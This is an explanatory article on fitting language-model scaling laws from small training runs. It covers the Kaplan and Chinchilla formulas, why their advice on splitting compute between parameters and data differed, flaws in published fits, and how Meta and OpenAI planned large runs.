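# Fitting scaling laws on small training runs to plan large ones

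## The loss formula and the two rules drawn from it for spending compute

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation used to train it. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict the performance of larger models they have not yet trained. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) presented the first widely used formulas. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) overturned the earlier paper's main practical advice.

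Developers fit scaling laws on small training runs because large ones are expensive. A developer usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can typically afford only one run at full scale, so it cannot try several designs and keep the best. Before that run starts, it has to choose how large a model to train and on how much text, since the same amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

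### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, measured on text outside its training data. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 2.0, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is about 14 percent.

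A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens it is trained on, and compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. For the transformer, the standard architecture, researchers use the approximation C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

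Loss falls with each of these quantities roughly along a power law, so multiplying the quantity by a given factor shrinks the loss by a fixed proportion, wherever on the curve one starts. If L = k/N^p, then log L = log k − p log N, so a power law "appears as a straight line on a log-log plot" (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*), with slope −p. The line is easy to extend, but the effect of a small error in its slope grows with every factor of ten the planner extends it.

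### The 2020 rule: put most of the money into size

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each vocabulary item and each position in the text into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them.

When only model size limited performance, loss fell as N^−0.076, so doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 percent. When only data limited performance, loss fell as D^−0.095. When compute was the limit and the model was the best size for it, loss fell as C^−0.050, or about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by a few percent at most, so a single number was enough to describe model size.

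For the planner, the important result was the allocation. Kaplan and colleagues asked which model size reached the lowest loss at each level of compute, and found

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. For a hundred times the compute, the factors were 29 and 3.5. Larger models learned more from each token, so it was efficient to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach.

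"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its own curves could not all hold. Under its rule, data grows so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below the loss attainable with that much data. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs), a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and called that point many orders of magnitude away. Within two years, developers were training models at the scale where the rule was expected to fail. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs.

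Few of them changed course. The largest models of the period kept growing while their training data stayed near 300 billion tokens, as the figures collected by Hoffmann and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
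| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### The 2022 formula and the split it implies

Chinchilla, in the last row, came out of a second and larger set of small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and trained each size for several different lengths. They described the final loss with one formula:

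L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. Kaplan and colleagues did not include an irreducible loss in their power laws, although they acknowledged that the trends must level off at some point.

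The best split of a fixed budget follows with a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and swells the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, a one percent increase in size buys exactly as much as a one percent increase in data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N yields

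N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The dispute between the two teams is therefore about the ratio of two exponents, α and β. If loss falls about as fast with data as with model size, α and β are nearly equal, and N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. For N to grow as C^0.73, β would have to be 2.7 times α.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, the last from this formula. A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), corrected the formula's constants, which moves the 0.46 to 0.51. With an exponent near 0.5, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections pair a 1-billion-parameter model with 20.2 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter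 model with 205 billion, which is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The rule makes planning a matter of one square root. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For Gopher's budget:

N = √(5.76 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 6.9 × 10^10, or 69 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 1.4 × 10^12, or 1.4 trillion tokens

Taken literally, the 2020 fit would have called for a model of about 800 billion parameters on the same budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers who care about the cost of running the model afterwards deliberately train smaller models on far more text.

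### The test against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. They had estimated that the best model size for that compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose the upper end. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. One of their methods compared model sizes at fixed compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, so its estimate for Chinchilla was an extrapolation of nearly 200-fold in compute.

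Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0, with higher scores in 51 subjects and lower scores in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests, it averaged 65.1 percent against 54.4 and did worse on only four. Its loss was also lower on every part of the Pile, a standard body of test text. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material.

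The formula accounts for the gap. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted, Gopher's expected loss is 1.97, of which 0.05 comes from limited size and 0.22 from limited data. Gopher was too large for its data. Chinchilla's expected loss is 1.92, with 0.09 from size and 0.14 from data. The same constants put the optimal size at 40 billion parameters, but the predicted loss there is also 1.92. Loss changes very little near the optimal size, so missing it by a factor of two does little harm. Kaplan and colleagues found much the same in 2020. By their fit, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach a given loss. An error in the exponent does more harm because the resulting error in model size grows with scale, and at Gopher's scale it had reached a factor of ten or more.

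The comparison is strong but not entirely clean, because Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly changed tokenizer and a different mix of the same data sources. There were only two large runs, and none at intermediate scales. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the optimal model size bend below a straight line at high compute, and warned that they might still be overestimating it.

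### Why the two rules differed

Both teams trained transformers on web text and fitted power laws to the results. Yet they disagreed badly, which is a warning to anyone who relies on the method. Finding the cause took four years.

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning-rate schedule helped tilt Kaplan and colleagues' result towards model size. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, and this lowering, or decay, reduces the loss markedly towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. A model measured at 10 billion tokens on that schedule has had almost no decay, so its loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues instead matched the schedule to the length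 of each run. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and data.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They rebuilt the 2020 set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two datasets, then corrected one suspected fault at a time and refitted the exponent for N after each correction. The work took more than 900 training runs.

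| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The first row sits above 0.73 because the raw 2020 fit was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues brought it down with a correction for having used one batch size throughout, and Porian and colleagues reproduced the corrected figure too, at 0.72.)

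The largest correction was to count the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every item in the vocabulary. The 2020 count left out about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models Porian and colleagues trained, and about 90 percent in the smallest, by omitting this layer. The next correction was to the warmup, which in 2020 lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. That is longer than the entire optimal run for a small model. Small models needed extra data just to finish warmup, which inflated their apparent need for data and made that need seem to grow very slowly with scale. The last correction was to tune the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the learning rate and one further optimizer setting to the size of the model.

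Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the decay as the remedy, but this moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final row, which agrees with Chinchilla, uses no decay. Decay lowers the loss considerably at both large and small scales, but it has little effect on which model size is best.

This result also bears on whether small runs can be trusted. Porian and colleagues used at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, less than a twenty-thousandth of Chinchilla's budget, and recovered Chinchilla's rule once they had fixed the set-up. On RefinedWeb, the best ratio of tokens to parameters ranged from 8 to 1,536 across budgets under the 2020 settings. With every correction, it stayed between 14 and 16. The small runs of 2020 misled people because of how the team counted compute and configured training, and the runs' small size did harm mainly by magnifying the effects of those choices.

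Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by algebra. Assuming Chinchilla's formula was true, they worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if they had left embeddings out of their counts and trained only small models. Embeddings make up a smaller share of a model's parameters as it grows. By the relation Pearce and Song fitted, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, while a model with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. Where embeddings dominate, total size grows only as the cube root of the non-embedding count. The size term in the loss formula then falls with an exponent of α/3 instead of α, and the exponent relating optimal model size to compute changes from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3+β). With the original Chinchilla constants, this second exponent rises from 0.46 to 0.72.

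Their full simulation, over 20 model sizes spanning the 2020 range, gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five real models, all under 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. When they trained each model for several run lengths, each with its own decay schedule, instead of using one schedule per model, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a fall.

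The two studies' corrections overlap. Porian and colleagues suspect that the 2020 models used the token embedding table as the last layer too, in which case both corrections add back the same number of parameters. The studies differ in how much they then have left to explain. Pearce and Song try to account for the published exponent of 0.73, from which a batch-size correction had already removed some of the distortion. Porian and colleagues start from the raw fit and need changes to warmup and tuning to remove the rest. Pearce and Song's algebra shows the mechanism more clearly, but Porian and colleagues' 900 runs are better evidence of what happened in actual training than Pearce and Song's five tiny models.

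The question came up again in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI at the time of the original paper, published an essay, "Scaling Laws, Honestly", that attributes the 2020 error to a bug. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives a sensational but fairly detailed account of the argument in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. In that account, every model got the same budget of about 130 billion tokens, and the learning rate decayed to zero at the end of it. Progress flattened as the rate approached zero, so it looked as if the models had learned all they could and more data would be useless. A sentence in the paper to the effect that results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule" then discouraged anyone from looking further.

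The description of the set-up is accurate. Kaplan and colleagues report 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, with decay to zero, and their paper does contain the sentence, though it refers to "results at convergence". The diagnosis is a version of the decay hypothesis, which both 2024 studies tested and found little support for. Porian and colleagues report that at the budgets they studied, which are similar to those of 2020, the best run never went past 10 billion tokens, and by then the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5 percent. The flattening at the end of the schedule therefore happened far from the points that determined the rule. The schedule did make the rule less accurate, but through the warmup at its start.

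"Bug" is also misleading because the error had more than one cause. The uncounted last layer comes closest to a single slip that a careful reader of the code could have caught, but it accounts for less than half of the gap between 0.86 and 0.50. The rest came from settings that were reasonable for large models and wrong for small ones. Still, a team in 2020 could have counted the last layer or shortened the warmup, so *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, a commentary on the affair, goes too far when it concludes that any team working under the conditions of that year would have drawn the same biased curve. According to the commentary, Almeida admits that he missed the problem too and asks for a corrective note on the original paper.

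## Fitting the formula to small runs, and errors that change the answer

The constants in a scaling law come from a curve fit, and different fitting methods can give different constants for the same training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used three fits that gave similar exponents for model size, but for a model of a trillion parameters, those fits implied training on 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens.

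### Three ways to fit the same runs

One procedure uses whole training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed the loss curve of every run to read off the loss at any amount of compute. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had seen by then. They fit power laws to these points to get the exponents. The procedure needs the loss throughout each run, although every lowest-loss point fell in the last 15 percent of its run, after most of the learning-rate decay. It gives the best model size and token count for a given compute budget, but no formula for the loss.

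The parabola method, which the paper calls IsoFLOP profiles or Approach 2, needs only final losses, but the runs must be in groups of equal compute. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The final losses at one budget form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and the lowest point of a parabola fitted to that valley estimates the best size. The slope of a straight line through the nine best sizes, plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, gives the exponent. This method does not give the full loss formula either.

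The direct fit, or Approach 3, does. It takes the final loss of every run, in any arrangement, and looks for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula closest to all of them at once. For each run, the error r is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss, which is roughly the percentage error. The fit minimizes the Huber loss of these errors:

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

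Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001. Beyond an error of about 0.1 percent, the penalty therefore grows in proportion to the error rather than its square, which keeps a few odd runs from distorting the whole fit. With a larger δ, the formula fitted the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger, held-out runs badly. No equation gives the best constants directly, so an optimizer has to search for them from a starting guess, and it may stop at a local minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result.

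### The published constants were wrong

The recommendation of 94 trillion tokens came from the direct fit. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI redid that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they converted the original paper's PDF into a vector-graphics file, in which each training run in one of the figures is a dot with exact coordinates and a colour. The dot's position gave them the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

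Their refitted constants differ most in the data term:

| Constants | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

Two faults explain the gap, and Hoffmann's team confirmed the more serious one. They had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. The optimizer stops when its progress falls below a set tolerance. Averaging made progress look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants. The other fault was rounding. Comments in the paper's source file give β as 0.2849, but the paper prints 0.28. Because the formula raises a number like 10^11 to this power, the missing 0.0049 inflates the data term by about 13 percent.

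Stopping the optimizer early also made the published confidence interval far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs and got an interval about 0.05 wide, which is about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would require 50² times as many runs, or about 600,000. Researchers estimate such intervals by refitting the formula to random resamples of the data. In this case, the optimizer barely moved from its starting values on each resample, so the estimates were nearly identical.

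Chinchilla's budget shows what the faults do to a training plan. With C = 5.76 × 10^23, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22, and the optimum formula gives

Published: G = (0.34 × 406.4 / (0.28 × 410.7))^(1/0.62) ≈ 1.34, so N ≈ 1.34 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4516 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10

Refitted: G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.12, so N ≈ 0.12 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 7.2 × 10^10

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
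|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refitted constants give an optimal size close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model DeepMind built. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of their estimated range because of data supply and computational efficiency, so the faulty fit did them no harm. Someone who followed the published formula would have trained a model less than half the size. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.981 for that smaller model and 1.974 for the optimal one. The difference is small, but an optimally sized model could reach 1.981 with about 20 percent less compute.

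The refit is itself imprecise. For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### The parabola method is biased

Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and many academic groups have used the parabola method, partly because it avoids the optimizer problems of the direct fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on noise-free losses generated from a known formula and found that it still gave the wrong optimum.

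The trouble is that the valley is not a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size relative to the best size for its budget. Along a fixed budget, the loss formula becomes

L = E + Pe^(−αw) + Qe^(βw), with αP = βQ

The third derivative at the lowest point is αP(β² − α²), which is zero only if α and β are equal. Otherwise one side of the curve is steeper than the other. A parabola is symmetric, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is shifted from the true one. The shift grows with the range of sizes in the experiment but is the same at every budget. The fitted exponent is therefore correct, but every recommended model size is off by the same factor.

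A second bias comes from having to guess where the valley lies before training anything. If the sampled range is off-centre by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again correct. If the range drifts further off-centre as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the study, gives the errors in the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs after fits to budgets of 10^17 to 10^21. In the drifting cases, the centre of the range moves from the true optimum to three times the optimal token count.

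| Range sampled around its centre | Chinchilla's exponents, centred | Chinchilla's exponents, drifting | α three times β, centred | α three times β, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times either way | −0.3% | +11.6% | −1.7% | +34.6% |
| 4 times | −1.3% | +9.8% | −6.5% | +30.0% |
| 8 times | −2.9% | +6.9% | −13.9% | +23.0% |
| 16 times | −5.1% | +3.1% | −23.1% | +14.0% |

A narrow range limits the bias from the valley's shape but makes a misplaced centre more harmful, so no single width is safe.

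Czech and colleagues then used real data from the small runs that Meta trained to plan Llama 3 405B, a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's published exponent for data, 0.537, but recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit to the same runs. If the direct fit is right, following the parabola's recommendation would waste 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million (90 percent interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million). When they removed compute budgets whose loss valleys were off-centre or barely curved, the two methods nearly agreed. This suggests that the parabola method was at fault, although nobody has trained a second 405-billion-parameter model to test which recommendation was better.

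Their remedy is a safer version of the direct fit. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly and the optimizer searches only over α and β. In one test case, this cut the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions of the search surface from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11, so the optimizer no longer stalls along nearly flat directions. But the method depends on minimizing squared errors in the loss itself, so it does not carry over directly to the Huber loss on logarithms.

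### Very different constants can fit almost equally well

A better optimizer cannot help if different constants fit the data about equally well. When the runs cover only part of the curve, a high floor with a steep approach can look much like a low floor with a gentle approach. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far such alternatives diverge. They applied the standard direct fit to four published sets of runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Llama 3, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget, at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the dataset, the compute needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times higher on the most pessimistic curve than on the most optimistic one.

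Some of that spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest achievable, which leaves room for many alternative fits, and a denser grid of starting points usually narrowed the range. But ambiguity can remain even with nearly perfect optimization. In a synthetic example with ten noisy data points, two curves whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12 percent gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed that example to be ambiguous, using data from a power law whose slope changes partway, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

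They propose a search that guarantees a fit within a chosen tolerance of the best one in the range searched. It rewrites each term A/x^α as C·r^s, where r = e^(−α), s = ln(x/x_min), x_min is the smallest x in the data, and C is the term's value at x_min. Since s is never negative, raising E, C or r never lowers the predicted loss of a training run. In any box, meaning a range for each constant, the lowest values of the constants therefore give the lowest prediction for each run, and the highest values give the highest. If the observed loss lies outside that interval, every set of constants in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Adding up these minimum errors across runs gives a minimum total error for the box. The search discards a box if this minimum exceeds the error of the best fit found so far, splits the others into smaller boxes, and stops when no remaining box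 could improve the fit by more than the tolerance.

A variant bounds the predictions of all near-optimal fits, so a researcher can report a range instead of the single curve most papers give. For a formula with three constants, each bound took under a minute. For Chinchilla's five constants at tight tolerances, the method needed more compute than Mlodozeniec and Frei had, so they used an ordinary local search on the real datasets. A local search can miss the extremes, so the true ranges are at least as wide as the ones they found. The guarantee covers only the fitting, not errors in the formula or the slight differences in loss between runs with different random seeds.

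### Model size and data interact

The formula itself may also be wrong. Chinchilla's version adds a term for size to a term for data, which implies that doubling a model's parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it is trained on. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Farseer, a set of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They estimated the slopes of the loss surface from neighbouring runs and found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. The additive formula fits well in the middle of the grid of model and data sizes, but its errors reach several percent at the corners, where a model is very large or very small for its data. For comparison, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 2.5 percent.

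The Skaling formula adds one exponent:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, the formula is the same as Chinchilla's. With k below 1, size and data reinforce each other, as in a formula Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on a second grid of 134 runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves. The average error for models larger than any in the fit fell from 1.48 to 0.47 percent on Farseer, and from 0.83 to 0.39 percent on their own grid. For three runs well beyond that grid in size and data, it fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent. Farseer's seven most distant runs showed almost no gain, at 2.46 against 2.31 percent.

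Unbalanced runs can also make predictions for balanced ones less accurate. Videau and colleagues fitted all of Farseer's runs that used less compute together and predicted the ones that used the most. The additive formula was least accurate at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the range around Chinchilla's rule, where its error was 3.47 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for Skaling.

Raising the sum to a power does not move its lowest point, so the equation for the best split keeps its form. But the fitted constants change, and so does the recommended number of tokens per parameter. On Farseer, the two formulas' recommendations differ about tenfold at ten times the compute covered by the data. Skaling's ratio falls there as compute grows, which agrees with the measured slopes, but on the second grid it rises. On the original Chinchilla runs and on a set of runs on code, k was between 0.77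 and 0.90, and the new formula did no better than the old one. The interaction evidently depends on the data and the training recipe.

Adding the exponent k makes the irreducible loss E even harder to estimate. On Farseer, E drops from 0.45 to 0.03 when k is free, because none of the runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off. A value that depends this much on one exponent can't be interpreted as the entropy of natural text, which is how Hoffmann and colleagues read E.

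### The 20-to-1 rule is sturdier than the formula

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), by contrast, describes a discrepancy that barely changed the answer. The parameter counts printed in the Chinchilla paper do not match the architectures printed beside them. A standard formula gives a different count for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by as much as 15.2 percent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues refitted the constants using the printed counts, the standard formula's counts, and a third set from a formula that reproduces most of the printed values. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

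They then deliberately corrupted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the recommended ratio by a constant but does not make it drift with scale, and random noise mostly widens the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters is more damaging. As the added amount went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio rose or fell with compute. Inflating the counts for small models while shrinking those for large ones also made the ratio change with compute.

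Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can rely on Chinchilla's advice, and the evidence supports them for the ratio at budgets near Chinchilla's. But they altered only the parameter counts and used the replication's corrected fitting code throughout, so their result doesn't cover a bad optimizer, a misplaced grid or a missing interaction. The error that made the ratio vary with budget is also realistic, since Kaplan and colleagues subtracted parameters in much the same way in 2020 by leaving out the embeddings. A stable ratio also doesn't make the predicted loss reliable, because the curves in *Ambiguous Fits* diverge even with the ratio held at 20.

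### What others need in order to check a fit

Few papers can be checked this way. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025). According to Open Athena's summary, over half did not fully specify the optimizer, the objective or the starting values. They also refitted three datasets using different optimizers, objectives and starting values. The results shifted unpredictably from one dataset to the next, and even a search from 4,500 starting points could give results far from the published figures.

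Authors who want others to check their fit should publish the size, token count and final loss of every run as numbers, not just as colours in a figure. They should list the runs they excluded and explain how they counted parameters and compute. They should also report the objective (including whether they summed or averaged the errors), the optimizer's stopping tolerance, the starting values and how they calculated any intervals. They should give the constants at full precision, since rounding β to two decimal places moved Chinchilla's recommended size from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion. Finally, they should report errors on runs larger than any they fitted. On Farseer, the additive formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss inside the grid, but its average error tripled on the most distant runs.

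## Planning a large training run from small ones

A curve fitted to small runs describes only models trained the same way, so a planner first fixes the training recipe. The recipe includes the architecture, data mixture, tokenizer and optimizer, and the rules for adjusting the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and batch size) as models grow. The planner then chooses a series of compute budgets, usually each a constant multiple of the one before, and the model sizes to train at each budget.

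The small models need to be tuned well before their losses are measured. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one of the same size, and if the small models are tuned worse than the large ones, the fitted line has the wrong slope, as happened in 2020. Repeating the search for good settings at full scale takes too much compute, so the settings have to carry over from small runs. Some teams use μ-parametrization, which rescales parts of the network so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same as models get wider. Others fit a separate power law to the best settings. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) used the first method for the learning rate and raised the batch size with the square root of the number of tokens.

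The planner trains the ladder of small runs, sets the largest one aside and fits the formula to the rest. If the prediction for that run is off by more than the difference the planner needs to detect, something is wrong with the recipe, the tuning or the formula, and the planner can fix it before spending the full budget. If the prediction holds, the planner refits with every run included and extrapolates to the full budget. Even then, a forecast that works over a tenfold increase in compute can still fail over a thousandfold one.

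### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to these models, where c is the irreducible loss. It made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without using any partial results from that run, and the final loss on a body of internal code was close to the prediction. But OpenAI published no numerical error and did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute, so outsiders can't check how good the forecast was.

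*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used small runs to choose the design of a large model. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. It used the parabola method to find the best model size at each budget, then fitted a power law relating the matching token count D to the budget C, D = 0.29 × C^0.53. At the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest small-run budget, the fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

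(The printed constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens. With the exponent at 0.537, the result is 15.8 trillion, so most of the gap is rounding.)

That plan has 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. With a data exponent of 0.537, the ratio grows as C^0.074, from about 22 at 10^22 FLOPs to 41 at the full budget. An error of 0.01 in the exponent would change the recommended number of tokens by about 9 percent over the same range of budgets. But Meta noticed that the loss curves became flatter around their minimums as budgets grew, so a moderate error in the split between parameters and tokens would raise the loss only slightly. It settled on 405 billion parameters, which allows about 15.6 trillion tokens within the budget. The modest waste that Czech and colleagues later estimated is consistent with these flatter curves.

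### Heavy use and scarce data

The compute-optimal split leaves out the compute used to run the model after training. A model needs about 2N operations for each token it processes. If it processes T tokens over its lifetime, training and running it take about 6ND + 2NT operations in total. When T is large, a smaller model trained for longer uses less total compute. It also answers faster and needs less memory.

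Meta's smaller Llama 3 models show how far developers take this. The model data collected in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) list both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions at 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 and 210 tokens per parameter. The refitted Chinchilla constants give a rough idea of the trade for the smaller one. They predict a loss of 2.02, which a compute-optimal model could reach with far less training:

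| | Compute-optimal model | Model the size of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.64 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Operations per token in use | 67 billion | 16 billion |

The small model takes 5.9 × 10^23 more operations to train but uses about 51 billion fewer for each token it processes after training. The reduction offsets the extra training computation after roughly 11 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 billion tokens a day would reach in under four months. The exact figures are unreliable because the constants come from DeepMind's data and the additive formula is least accurate when a model is very small for its data.

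A planner can still forecast the loss of a model trained on many tokens per parameter if some of the small runs also use many tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter, from experiments that took 300 times less compute. Runs with only five tokens per parameter did not fit the trend.

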